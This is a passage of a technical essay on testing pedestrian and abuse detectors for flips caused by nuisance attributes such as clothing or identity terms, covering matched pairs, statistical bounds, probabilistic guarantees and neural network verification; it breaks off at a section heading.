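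At night, with low beams, the same car gave a warning in none of seven crossing runs and in four of the seven others. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance 7% of the time, just above the usual limit of 5%, so Hsu counts the car as consistent. But seven runs in each condition are too few to justify that. Two other cars count as consistent only because they gave no warning in any low-beam run.

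Hsu's comparison also changes more than one thing, because the mannequin's speed varied between 0 and 8 km/h along with its direction. It can therefore show that a car is inconsistent, but not whether speed or direction is responsible.

### Faulty edits

Step 3 is the hardest step when the images are edited. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) compared three editing programs on 200 images from each collection it tested. The instructions included replacing the background and removing a watermark. An edit was usable if it changed the intended feature, left the main object intact and passed an automatic check. The best program produced usable edits 38.8% of the time, on average over three collections.

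Leaving the failed edits in the test distorts the flip rate. Suppose a change of clothes flips the decision for 10% of people, and a tester makes 1,000 pairs. If 612 of the edits changed nothing, the tester will find about 39 flips instead of 100. An edit that damages the person's outline can raise the rate by causing a flip that the clothing would not have caused.

People can remove many of the bad pairs. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) used an image editor to change the apparent gender of faces, then had annotators discard unconvincing results. The annotators followed guidelines based on nine features, including the jawline, hairline and facial hair.

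Even a convincing edit may introduce a difference that the tester did not intend. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) used real photographs in which only the face had been changed, so a new face could look out of place on the original body. To check whether this explained the gender gaps in the models' answers, the researchers repeated the analysis using only images where the new face matched the original person's gender. The gaps remained but were somewhat larger in the other images, so the mismatch may have contributed. A tester could check clothing edits in a similar way by having the editor replace a black coat with another black coat. Any flips would then come from the editing or from small differences between the coats.

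### Random, exhaustive and directed search

Testers can rarely run every pair, so they have to choose some. The simplest method is to choose at random. Christakis and colleagues tested 32 requirements this way on models trained with seven datasets, running 5,000 tests per requirement and repeating each set ten times with different random choices. Most of the requirements restricted the direction in which an output could change, rather than requiring it to stay the same. For example, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime should not give a lower risk to someone with more offences.

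The researchers found violations of 26 of the 32 requirements. Their frequency varied widely:

| Requirement | Average number of distinct violations in 5,000 tests |
|---|---|
| Adding positive comments to a hotel review must not make the predicted sentiment more negative | 876 |
| More misdemeanours must not lower the predicted risk of reoffending (neural network) | 620 |
| The same requirement (decision tree) | 0 |
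| If the model recognises a blurred digit, it must recognise the sharp original | 16 |
| If the model recognises a spoken command with added noise, it must recognise it without the noise | 14 |

The digit classifier sometimes recognised a blurred digit but failed on the sharp one, a fault that its 98% accuracy did not reveal. No model violated the other six requirements, but in four of these cases the feature almost never affected the models' output. For example, a model that ignores the number of offences will never lower the predicted risk when that number rises. Ignoring the feature would be desirable if it were clothing, but a serious fault if it were the presence of a person.

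Random pairs also show how common flips are, if the tester draws people and outfits in the proportions found on the road. But random pairs are a poor way to find rare flips. If one outfit in 10,000 causes a flip, a random sample of 5,000 outfits will probably miss it.

Sometimes the number of possible changes is small enough to try them all. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, did this with a program called VeriVis. Pixel values in a digital image are whole numbers, so adding any amount between −100 and 100 to every pixel gives only about 200 different images, even though a brightness setting can take infinitely many values. Rotation also gives a finite number of images, because a pixel moves to a new position only when its path crosses the halfway line between two positions. For rotations of up to 2° in either direction, the maximum number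 of different images ranges from about 8,400 to 226,000, depending on the size of the photograph.

VeriVis generates every one of these images and runs the detector on each. If the answer never changes, the requirement holds for that photograph and that kind of change. The method doesn't need access to the detector's internal workings, so Pei and colleagues could also use it on commercial image-recognition services.

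One study tested a single network, MobileNet, on 100,000 photographs with four kinds of change, including mirror images and a form of smoothing. Depending on the change, the network's answer stayed the same throughout for 28.5% to 34.6% of the photographs. Its accuracy on the unaltered photographs was 70.7%, so it must have changed its answer on many that it first classified correctly.

On a laptop, checking all brightness levels for one photograph with a larger network took 5 seconds, and checking all rotations took about 12 minutes. Combining changes multiplies the number of cases to check. With 200 brightness levels and 400 ways to shift the image, each photograph has 80,000 combinations.

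Directed search looks for a flip instead of testing every case. The program calculates which small change to the attribute would lower the score most, makes that change and repeats until the decision flips or time runs out. This can find a rare flip quickly, but if the search fails, a flip may still exist. Pei and colleagues compared the two methods for brightness, and the exhaustive one, VeriVis, found up to 64.8 times as many violations as directed search. The flips were scattered across brightness levels with no obvious pattern, so a step-by-step search can easily miss them.

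However, that figure exaggerates the practical difference because it includes every brightness level at which the answer was wrong. A tester needs only one flip to show that a detector violates the requirement for a photograph. A fairer comparison would count the photographs in which a flip existed but the directed search found none.

For clothing, exhaustive testing works only with a fixed list. Twenty outfits, ten poses, three lighting levels and two crossing directions make 1,200 simulated scenes, which a computer can easily run, but the result covers no other outfit or pose. A directed search could move reflective strips around the body and vary their brightness until the detector no longer detects the person. The tester could then have that outfit made and test it on a track. The share of flips among the outfits tried would not show how often flips occur on the road, because the search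 looks for failures.

### Ordering backgrounds by meaning

Rotation angles have a natural order, so a tester can see whether a detector fails at 5° or only at 90°. Backgrounds and clothes have no such order, so testing with randomly chosen backgrounds shows how often the detector fails but not whether it fails in likely scenes or only in absurd ones.

Liao, Zhang and Chen (2022), in *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, order backgrounds by how closely their contents are related to those of the original image. The method works as follows:

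1. A program lists the objects it recognises in the photograph, such as sky and trees, and does the same for a large collection of possible backgrounds.
2. Another program calculates how often objects appear together. If 1,000 images contain a tree and 400 of these also contain a road, the link from "tree" to "road" has a strength of 0.4.
3. The tester follows these links outwards from the objects in the photograph. Closely related objects lead to likely backgrounds, and longer chains lead to less likely ones.
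4. The tester cuts out the main object and pastes it onto backgrounds at different distances. Any background that already contains an object of the same kind is left out, because the detector might recognise that one instead.

Liao and colleagues trained 250 image classifiers and tested them on backgrounds from a collection of 20,000. Three specialists examined charts of the results and rated each classifier as invariant, borderline or not invariant. Their agreement was 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. A program trained on two-thirds of these ratings agreed with the majority verdict on about 80% of the remaining classifiers. That level of agreement may be good enough for sorting many models, but it is a weak basis for approving a hazard detector.

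Pasting can also leave visible edges around the object. A useful control would be to cut out the object and paste it back onto its original background, so that any flip must come from the cutting and pasting.

Liao and colleagues suggest clothing as a future application. An order based on which things appear together would probably put a road worker's suit far from an ordinary street scene. That would help a tester describe where flips occur, but it would not make a flip on the suit less serious.

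### Pedestrian detection by age and skin tone

In most studies of whether detectors treat pedestrians equally, researchers label the people in ordinary street images and compare how often a detector misses each group. They do not use matched pairs, because they cannot photograph the same person as both a child and an adult on the same day.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, did this for eight detectors and 8,311 images. The miss rates below are averages over the detectors:

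| Group | People labelled | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19,524 | 23.75% |
| Children | 591 | 43.89% |
| Men | 8,805 | 20.32% |
| Women | 7,265 | 21.52% |
| Lighter skin | 2,724 | 30.15% |
| Darker skin | 789 | 29.71% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. But children are smaller, and Li and colleagues found that the people the detectors missed tended to occupy small areas of the image. The gap could be due to size rather than to a child's proportions or clothes. A matched test could place a child dummy and an adult dummy at distances where they appear equally tall. This would help engineers find the cause, but the gap is dangerous even if size explains it, because children on the road are smaller.

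For skin tone, the average difference was only 0.44 percentage points, but the detectors varied. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. Three of the four specialised pedestrian detectors missed people with darker skin more often, though not significantly.

Earlier work had suggested otherwise. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) reported worse detection of people with darker skin, in a comparison limited to nearby and largely unobstructed pedestrians. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which used 1,000 images for each skin tone, the detector generally found people with lighter skin more often, but its average confidence in the people it found did not differ significantly between skin tones. The advantage for lighter skin was clear in good light and largely disappeared in dim light.

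Such disagreements are expected when groups differ in more than the attribute under study. Suppose a detector misses 10% of nearby pedestrians and 40% of distant ones, regardless of skin tone. If 30% of one group and 50% of another are far away, the miss rates will be 19% and 25%. The detector appears to treat the groups differently, although changing a person's skin tone would never change its decision. Distance can also hide a real effect, if the group that the detector is worse at detecting at any given distance stands closer.

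The same problem affects Li and colleagues' finding that detectors missed women more often than men at night. By day, the average miss rates were 17.3% for women and 17.2% for men. At night they were 36.6% and 33.2%, and six of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often. Clothing, height and distance could each explain part of the difference, but the images do not show how much.

A later, larger study, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), compared eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. It examined posture, which a program worked out from marked joint positions. The detectors were biased against people with their legs together, with straight elbows or seen from the side. The side view is particularly important because drivers usually see people crossing the road from that angle.

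With so many pedestrians, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so Khoshkdahan and colleagues also reported the size of each effect. To check whether distance explained the results, they repeated the analysis on people at least 110 pixels tall. This controls for distance, but the groups still differ in other ways. For example, one detector's miss rate was about 32 percentage points higher when the left ankle was hidden and about 16 points higher when the left shoulder was hidden. People whose ankles are hidden are often standing behind a parked car that hides their knees too, so the 32-point difference is not the effect of the ankle alone.

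More data makes the miss-rate estimates more precise but doesn't remove other differences between the groups being compared. A simulator could remove them by rendering the same figure at the same spot with two skin tones, or with the legs together and then apart. It could also show whether changing the attribute makes the detector miss some figures and detect others it had missed, since these changes can cancel out and leave the miss rates equal.

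### Identity terms in text moderation

Matched pairs are much easier to make for text, because the tester often needs to change only one word. For an abusive language detector, the hazard is abuse, and the nuisance attribute is the group a harmless sentence mentions.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon, Li and colleagues studied a detector of toxic comments trained on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so the detector learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. They tested for this bias by running the detector on sentence templates filled with different identity terms. Adding harmless sentences with these terms to the training data reduced the bias without making the detector worse overall.

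Garg, Perot and colleagues compared the two halves of each pair directly in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2019). In their example, a detector classed "Some people are gay" as toxic but not "Some people are straight". They also pointed out that some pairs should not receive the same score. An insult may depend on a stereotype about one group and lose much of its meaning when the tester substitutes another group. Requiring equal scores is therefore safer for harmless sentences than for abusive ones.

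*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) added controls that a simple word swap lacks. It contains 3,728 short texts in 29 categories, 18 of hateful texts and 11 of harmless texts that resemble them, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it. A detector that ignored all identity terms or never reported abuse would do badly on the hateful texts. The models that Röttger and colleagues tested reacted too strongly to particular words and performed unevenly across the groups mentioned.

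Commercial systems still had this fault in 2025. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries based on four datasets to five widely used moderation services. The services often relied on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged replies that opposed hatred and harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hatred in coded language. The services from OpenAI and Amazon did slightly better than the others but shared these weaknesses.

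An identity term can thus make the detector flag harmless text, and the term's absence can help indirect abuse go undetected. Moving the threshold would only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other, and the detector would still rely on the term.

### What official braking tests leave out

Official tests of pedestrian braking vary the speed, the pedestrian's path and sometimes the lighting, but they do not compare different clothing. The US rule FMVSS 127, adopted in 2024, includes runs in daylight and in darkness, with both low and high beams. Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars in Europe, also tests by day and at night. UN Regulation 152, used for EU type approval (the official permission to sell a model), specifies a pedestrian test in daylight.

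All three rely on the international standard ISO 19206-2 for their dummies, an adult and a child that look like real pedestrians to cameras and radar. The usual adult dummy wears a black top and blue trousers. Using the same clothes everywhere makes the results comparable between cars and laboratories. But the tests then contain no matched pairs for clothing, so a car could pass every run and still miss the same dummy in a road worker's suit.

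Hsu collected the limitations listed in the owner's manuals of the eleven cars. Five manuals list clothing as a limitation: clothes that blend into the background, oversized clothes, clothes that hide the outline of the body and, in one case, "special clothing". The test scenarios were designed to exclude most of the unfavourable factors in the manuals and to concentrate on common conditions. Owners therefore learn that clothing may defeat the system, but not which clothes do so, at what speed or how often.

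## What a clean test record establishes

Suppose a manufacturer adds clothing to its own tests, runs the detector on 3,000 matched pairs, and finds no flips. This result limits how common flips can be, but it does not prove that they never happen.

### The bound for zero flips

Let *p* be the flip rate, the probability that a randomly drawn pair flips. A single pair comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent pairs all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains solves

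(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

With 3,000 clean pairs, the flip rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. If cars with this detector meet ten million pedestrians, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 encounters in which a change of outfit would change the decision. To lower the bound to one in a million, the manufacturer needs about three million clean pairs.

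The 95% means that if the true rate is above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of such tests will come out clean. It is not the probability that this detector's rate is below 0.1%, which also depends on what the testers knew beforehand. A detector that flips on 1 pair in 10,000 will pass a test of 3,000 pairs 74% of the time.

If some pairs do flip, the manufacturer can still calculate how high the rate could be. For *k* flips, the exact upper bound is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer flips have a probability of 5%:

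Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*.

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* pairs out of *n*.

| Flips observed | Observed rate in 3,000 pairs | Upper bound for 3,000 pairs | Pairs needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% | 10,500 |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% | 17,000 |

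The tester has to fix the number of pairs in advance, because adding pairs until the bound looks good enough raises the chance of a false pass above 5%.

### Combinations of conditions

The bound applies to the average over the whole test, and a low average can hide a combination of conditions in which the detector flips often. Suppose the test covers 8 lighting levels, 12 garments, 6 poses and 5 backgrounds. That makes 8 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 combinations, or cells, so 3,000 pairs average about one per cell. If the tester draws the cells at random, about 1,000 of them will get no pair.

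Even a cell with one clean pair is still almost untested. For *n* = 1, the equation gives 1 − *p* = 0.05, so the record shows only that the flip rate in that cell is below 95%. Bounding the flip rate at 0.1% in every cell takes about 3,000 clean pairs per cell, or 8.6 million in total.

Testers can reduce this number by assuming that some conditions make no difference. If a garment has the same effect in every light, pose and background, the test contains 250 pairs per garment, and the bound for each garment is 1.2%. But the assumption may be wrong. In the IIHS test, the reflective jacket improved the Mazda's braking at 10 lux and worsened it at 20.

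### Assumptions behind the bound

The calculation assumes independent pairs. Suppose the 3,000 pairs come from 30 video clips with 100 frames each, and the frames of a clip are so similar that they all flip or none do. The tester then has only 30 independent results, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. The same problem arises if a simulator has only 30 pedestrian figures and flips depend mainly on body shape.

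The test must also draw people and outfits in the proportions that the cars will encounter. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 1,000 wears road workers' clothing, and the detector flips on half of them and on nobody else. Its overall flip rate is 0.05%, and it has a 22% chance of passing a test with 3,000 random pairs. Near a construction site where half of the pedestrians wear this clothing, its flip rate is 25%.

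The bound applies only to the version the manufacturer tested, so a software update can make the record obsolete, even if the update is meant to correct a flip. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the program. They conclude that the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Retraining a neural network on the pairs that flipped changes parameters that also affect its output on other images.

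Finally, the developers must not use the test pairs to improve or select the detector. If they train on those 3,000 pairs, the detector may learn the right answers for only those pairs. Selection is harder to notice. Suppose the developers produce 20 versions, each with a true flip rate of 0.1%, and test them on separate sets of 3,000 pairs. Each version has a 5% chance of a clean record, so there is a 64% chance that at least one of them passes. If the manufacturer publishes only that result, readers can't tell that it was due to luck.

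### Very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem long before machine learning, when computers began to control aircraft. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, there is about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to demonstrate by testing that a system has a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours before failing. The average wait for the first failure would therefore be more than a million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. A single failure would give only a very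 rough estimate of the rate, so a reliable estimate would take even longer.

In one experiment on finding and repairing faults, the first six repairs reduced the probability that a program failed on an input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to be reliable enough, but finding the last of these faults would take about 340,000 years, because the faults that show up often are repaired first, leaving the ones that show up rarely.

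Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier beliefs with new evidence. If an observer starts with no useful knowledge and sees a program run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. The formula is almost the same for matched pairs. After 3,000 clean pairs, there is a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will also be clean, but only a 0.03% chance that the next ten million will be. An observer with strong evidence from elsewhere can be more confident, but most of that confidence then comes from the other evidence rather than the test.

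This argument rules out demonstrating extremely low rates, but not moderate ones. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability at least sometimes, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. Butler and Finelli also allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. They calculated that a system that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input, would need 1.3 years of testing. A program that examines a few photographs of moles each day is closer to this case than an aircraft's control system is.

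Testing a pedestrian detector on three million pairs requires six million runs. On a track, at two minutes a run, they would take 23 years of continuous driving. A simulator that processes ten pairs a second would finish in three and a half days, but the bound of one in a million would then apply only to simulated pedestrians. If the simulator renders reflective tape as ordinary white cloth, it does so in every pair, so running more pairs will not correct the error.

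### Average rates and worst cases

A detector with a flip rate of 0.1% may flip on every road worker and on nobody else. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that no average can justify such a pattern. They accept that automated cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but do not think this is enough. In one of their hypothetical examples, road deaths fall by half, but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They name road workers, children and people in distinctive ethnic clothing among the groups who should not have to bear more risk so that others bear less.

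An average rate can also change without any change in the detector. Suppose the detector flips only on a jacket that 1 person in 10,000 wears. If the jacket becomes fashionable and 1 person in 50 wears it, the flip rate rises from 0.01% to 2%. An adversary can also cause such a rise. Pedestrians have little reason to evade a car's hazard detector, but someone smuggling a weapon through an airport will look for a wrapping that defeats the scanner. If such a wrapping exists, its rarity in ordinary luggage offers no protection.

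Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues the opposite for settings without an adversary. Safety engineering limits how often a system may fail, so the risk usually only has to be below an acceptable threshold, not zero. The car industry's definition of safety in ISO 26262 fits this view, since it requires the absence of *unreasonable* risk, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). A requirement covering all inputs would rule out a detector whose output changed for a single outfit that nobody will ever wear, even if the detector would save many lives.

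Making a detector withstand the worst case can also make it less accurate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls the usual method, training on the most damaging changes that a search can find, overly conservative, and proposes robustness to most changes instead of all. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 image classifiers and found that worst-case training reduced accuracy on unaltered images. A detector trained this way might flip less often but miss more pedestrians overall.

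Defenders of risk limits can answer Koopman and Widen by setting a separate limit for each group. If 1 pedestrian in 1,000 is a road worker, a random sample needs about three million pairs to include 3,000 road workers, but a tester can make those 3,000 pairs directly. Koopman makes a similar proposal in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, where he writes that automated cars need not be perfect but should meet several thresholds at once, including no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group. A manufacturer can also watch for new fashions and repeat the test when they appear.

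But separate limits protect only the groups that somebody thought to test. A tester who treated "people in reflective clothing" as one group and used only a vest would have passed all six of ADAC's cars, even though nearly all of them failed when the person wore workwear. Watching for new fashions may also reveal a dangerous garment only after it has led to crashes.

A low flip rate also doesn't show that flips are hard to find. According to *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), earlier work found that training on random changes makes a network more reliable under random changes but leaves its worst-case robustness near zero. Zhang and colleagues found that worst-case training usually improves both, whereas training aimed at random changes does not. These experiments used small pixel changes, so they don't show how often the same gap occurs when clothing changes.

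The answer therefore depends partly on who chooses the input. In pedestrian braking, nobody is trying to cause a flip, so it is reasonable to require a limit on the flip rate for each garment and each group of people, provided the list is thorough. In weapons screening or spam filtering, an opponent chooses the input, so a low average flip rate is not enough.

### Guarantees between testing and proof

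Some methods give more than an average rate but less than a proof for every input. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) considers probabilistic guarantees more feasible than worst-case ones for complex systems, but warns that they may miss rare events. To interpret such a guarantee, we need to know what it covers without exception and where it allows a probability of failure:

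| Guarantee | Inputs covered | Changes covered | Role of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record of matched pairs | an average over the population | an average over the outfits drawn | 95% confidence in the bound |
| Bound on the share of a variation set that flips | one chosen input | most changes | the permitted share of flips, often with a confidence level as well |
| PROSAC, a test of worst-case risk | an average over the population | all settings on a fixed list | a limited chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model |
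| Randomised smoothing | one chosen input | all changes up to a certain size | confidence in the certified size |

For one pedestrian, Zhao's local probabilistic robustness is the share of outfits that leave the decision unchanged. A tester can estimate it by drawing outfits at random, with the same 3/*n* limit as before. Adaptive multilevel splitting needs fewer samples for rare flips because it uses the score as well as the decision. The program draws many outfits, keeps the 10% with the lowest scores, makes new outfits similar to those, and repeats. If it takes six rounds to reach the threshold, the flip probability is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Like directed search, this method can miss a flip if one unusual garment causes a sudden drop in the score.

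Other tools analyse the network's calculations. *BaB-prob* (2025) checks whether a network keeps its decision about one image, by a required margin, when random noise alters it. Its experiments required a probability of at least 95%, so up to 5% of the noisy copies could still fail. It estimates some of the probabilities by sampling, so those results also carry a confidence level. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide the input space into regions and look for those that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If the safe regions have a total probability of 97% and the unsafe ones 1%, the probability of failure is between 1% and 3%. This range is guaranteed, but only for the stated distribution of inputs.

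Combining many local results can produce claims that are hard to understand. A tester might report, with 95% confidence, that for at least 99% of pedestrians, no more than 1% of outfits cause a flip. For the remaining pedestrians, any number of outfits could cause one. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) criticise such nested probabilities because each level adds another number to justify, and they propose a single measure based on a hypothesis test instead.

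Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PROSAC*, test whether a model is safe against an attack, a program that alters images to cause mistakes. The attack has adjustable settings, such as the number of steps it takes. For each setting, the risk is the share of all inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The test works as follows:

1. Assume that at least one setting on the list has a risk above a limit α.
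2. Run the attack on a sample of images and calculate, for each setting, how surprising the results would be if its risk were above α. This number is the p-value, and a smaller one means stronger evidence of safety.
3. Take the largest p-value of all the settings.
4. Declare the model safe only if even this p-value is at most ζ, the permitted chance of passing an unsafe model.

The experiments used 1,000 images, with α = 10% and ζ = 5%. The published formula allows a model to fail on roughly 80 of them under the worst setting and still pass. That would be far too many failures for emergency braking, but a tester can choose a smaller α.

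The same logic works for a list of garments. The tester assumes that at least one garment has a flip rate above 0.1% and rejects this only if every garment passes its own test. With 12 garments, this takes about 3,000 clean pairs each, or 36,000 in total. Testing more garments does not require a stricter limit for each, because the detector passes only if every garment does, and a garment with a flip rate above 0.1% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

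Feng and colleagues save time by using a search program to look for the worst setting, and set a stricter pass mark to allow for errors in the search. The theorem covers only the listed settings of one named attack, with a fixed limit on how much the attack may change the image. This is narrower than Feng's statement in an interview with AIhub, *Provably safe certification for machine learning models under adversarial attacks* (2025), that the method certifies a model against any kind of attack.

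Randomised smoothing covers every change up to a certain size, including changes that no tester has tried, but it does so by replacing the detector. The new detector makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the original detector on all of them and reports the most common answer. A small change to the image can only slightly alter how often each answer occurs, so a large majority cannot disappear at once. For two possible answers, the formula in *Position* (2025) reduces to

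*r* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, *p* is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The answer is the same for every image within distance *r*, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Suppose σ is 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, and the detector reports a hazard in all of 100,000 noisy copies. At 95% confidence, *p* is at least 0.99997, so *r* is about 1.0. If reflective strips brighten 1,000 pixels by 0.9 each, the distance is 0.9 × √1,000, or about 28, which is far outside the guarantee. Extending the guarantee that far with the same number of copies would require a σ of about 7, and that much noise would hide any pedestrian.

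The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed detector. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that this detector tends to perform poorly unless developers train the original to cope with noise. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that smoothing usually uses tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of each input, far too many for a car that must decide within a fraction of a second.

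Researchers have extended the method to geometric changes such as rotation, and some now replace the noise with more realistic variations. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) does this for radar images, using a generative model to produce other views of the same object. This improved accuracy both on unaltered images and under several attacks, but took more computation than adding noise. A pedestrian detector could similarly take a vote over copies of each image edited to show the pedestrian in different outfits. However, the radar results are measurements under particular attacks, and the vote would depend on how realistic the edited outfits were.

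## Proving the property for every input in a set

There are always untested inputs between the ones a tester tries. A verification program covers them by calculating limits on the score that hold for every input in a set. For a very small network, we can do this by hand.

### A proof by hand

Suppose a detector receives two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, *s*, measures how closely a figure in the image resembles a person in shape, and the second, *r*, measures how much light its clothing reflects. The detector calculates

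score = ReLU(*s* + 0.2*r*) + ReLU(*s* − 0.2*r*)

and reports a hazard if the score is at least 1.1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each ReLU is one unit of the network. Reflectance is the nuisance attribute, so the variation set of an input contains every input with the same *s* and any *r* from 0 to 1.

Take a figure with *s* = 0.6. The simplest calculation finds the range of each unit and adds the ranges:

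1. *s* + 0.2*r* lies between 0.6 and 0.8.
2. *s* − 0.2*r* lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
3. Neither can be negative, so ReLU changes nothing, and the score lies between 1.0 and 1.4.

The lower limit is below the threshold, so this doesn't prove that the detector always reports a hazard. It doesn't show a flip either. The range is too wide because the calculation adds the lowest value of the first unit, which occurs at *r* = 0, to the lowest value of the second, which occurs at *r* = 1, and *r* cannot be both. Splitting the range of *r* in half reduces this error:

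| Reflectance *r* | First unit | Second unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 1.1 to 1.3 |

The score is at least 1.1 in both halves, so the detector reports a hazard for every possible reflectance.

With the threshold lowered to 0.25, the property fails for a fainter figure with *s* = 0.1. At *r* = 0, the score is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and the detector reports no hazard. At *r* = 1, the first unit gives 0.3 and the second gives zero, so the score is 0.3 and the detector reports a hazard. This pair is a counterexample, so further splitting could not produce a proof.

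### Bound propagation

Calculating limits layer by layer is called bound propagation. The version above uses only ranges, so it loses the information that both units depend on the same *r*. Linear bound propagation keeps a formula for each unit instead. At *s* = 0.6, both units are always positive, so their formulas can simply be added:

(0.6 + 0.2*r*) + (0.6 − 0.2*r*) = 1.2.

The reflectance cancels out, and the proof needs no splitting.

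A unit whose input can be positive or negative is harder to handle, because ReLU is not linear across zero. At *s* = 0.1, the input to the second unit, *z* = 0.1 − 0.2*r*, runs from −0.1 to 0.1. The program encloses ReLU(*z*) between two straight lines. The upper line is 0.5*z* + 0.05, which touches ReLU at both ends of the range. The lower line can be α*z* for any α between 0 and 1.

With the first unit added, the upper line limits the score to 0.2 + 0.1*r*, which is at most 0.3. The lower limit is 0.1 with α = 0, but with α = 1 the reflectance cancels again and the limit rises to 0.2, the true minimum. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe how the winning program, α,β-CROWN, adjusts such limits automatically to make them as tight as possible. This matters a great deal in a deep network, because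 any slack in one layer widens the limits in the next.

### Branch and bound

When the limits are too wide to settle the question, a program can split the problem and calculate new limits for each part, as we did with the reflectance. In this method, called branch and bound, the program sets aside each part it has proved and splits the others again, until it has proved every part or found a counterexample.

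The program can split the units into cases, positive or zero, as well as splitting the inputs. At *s* = 0.1, the second unit is positive when *r* is below 0.5, and the score is then exactly 0.2. When *r* is above 0.5, the unit gives zero and the score is 0.1 + 0.2*r*. Within each case the network is a single linear formula, so the program can calculate exact limits. Splitting inputs works well when only a few numbers vary, such as brightness and contrast, but it is impractical when thousands of pixels vary independently.

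A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Adding ranges without splitting is sound, but it is incomplete because it failed to prove the property at *s* = 0.6, where the property held. Branch and bound can be complete for ReLU networks, because it can keep splitting until it has fixed every unit as positive or zero.

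SobolBox, a tool in the competition, was not sound because it samples many inputs and can report that a property holds when it has found no violation. The organisers counted 55 of its results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and 437 when they allowed counterexamples a tiny tolerance for rounding. They deducted 150 points for an incorrect result and awarded 10 for a correct one.

They introduced the tolerance because some counterexamples broke the property on one computer but not on another that rounded differently. Rounding affects proofs too. Our split calculation gave a lower limit of exactly 1.1, the same as the threshold, so even a tiny rounding error could have invalidated the proof. A verifier has to allow for rounding both in its own arithmetic and in the detector's, or leave a margin.

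### Joining two copies

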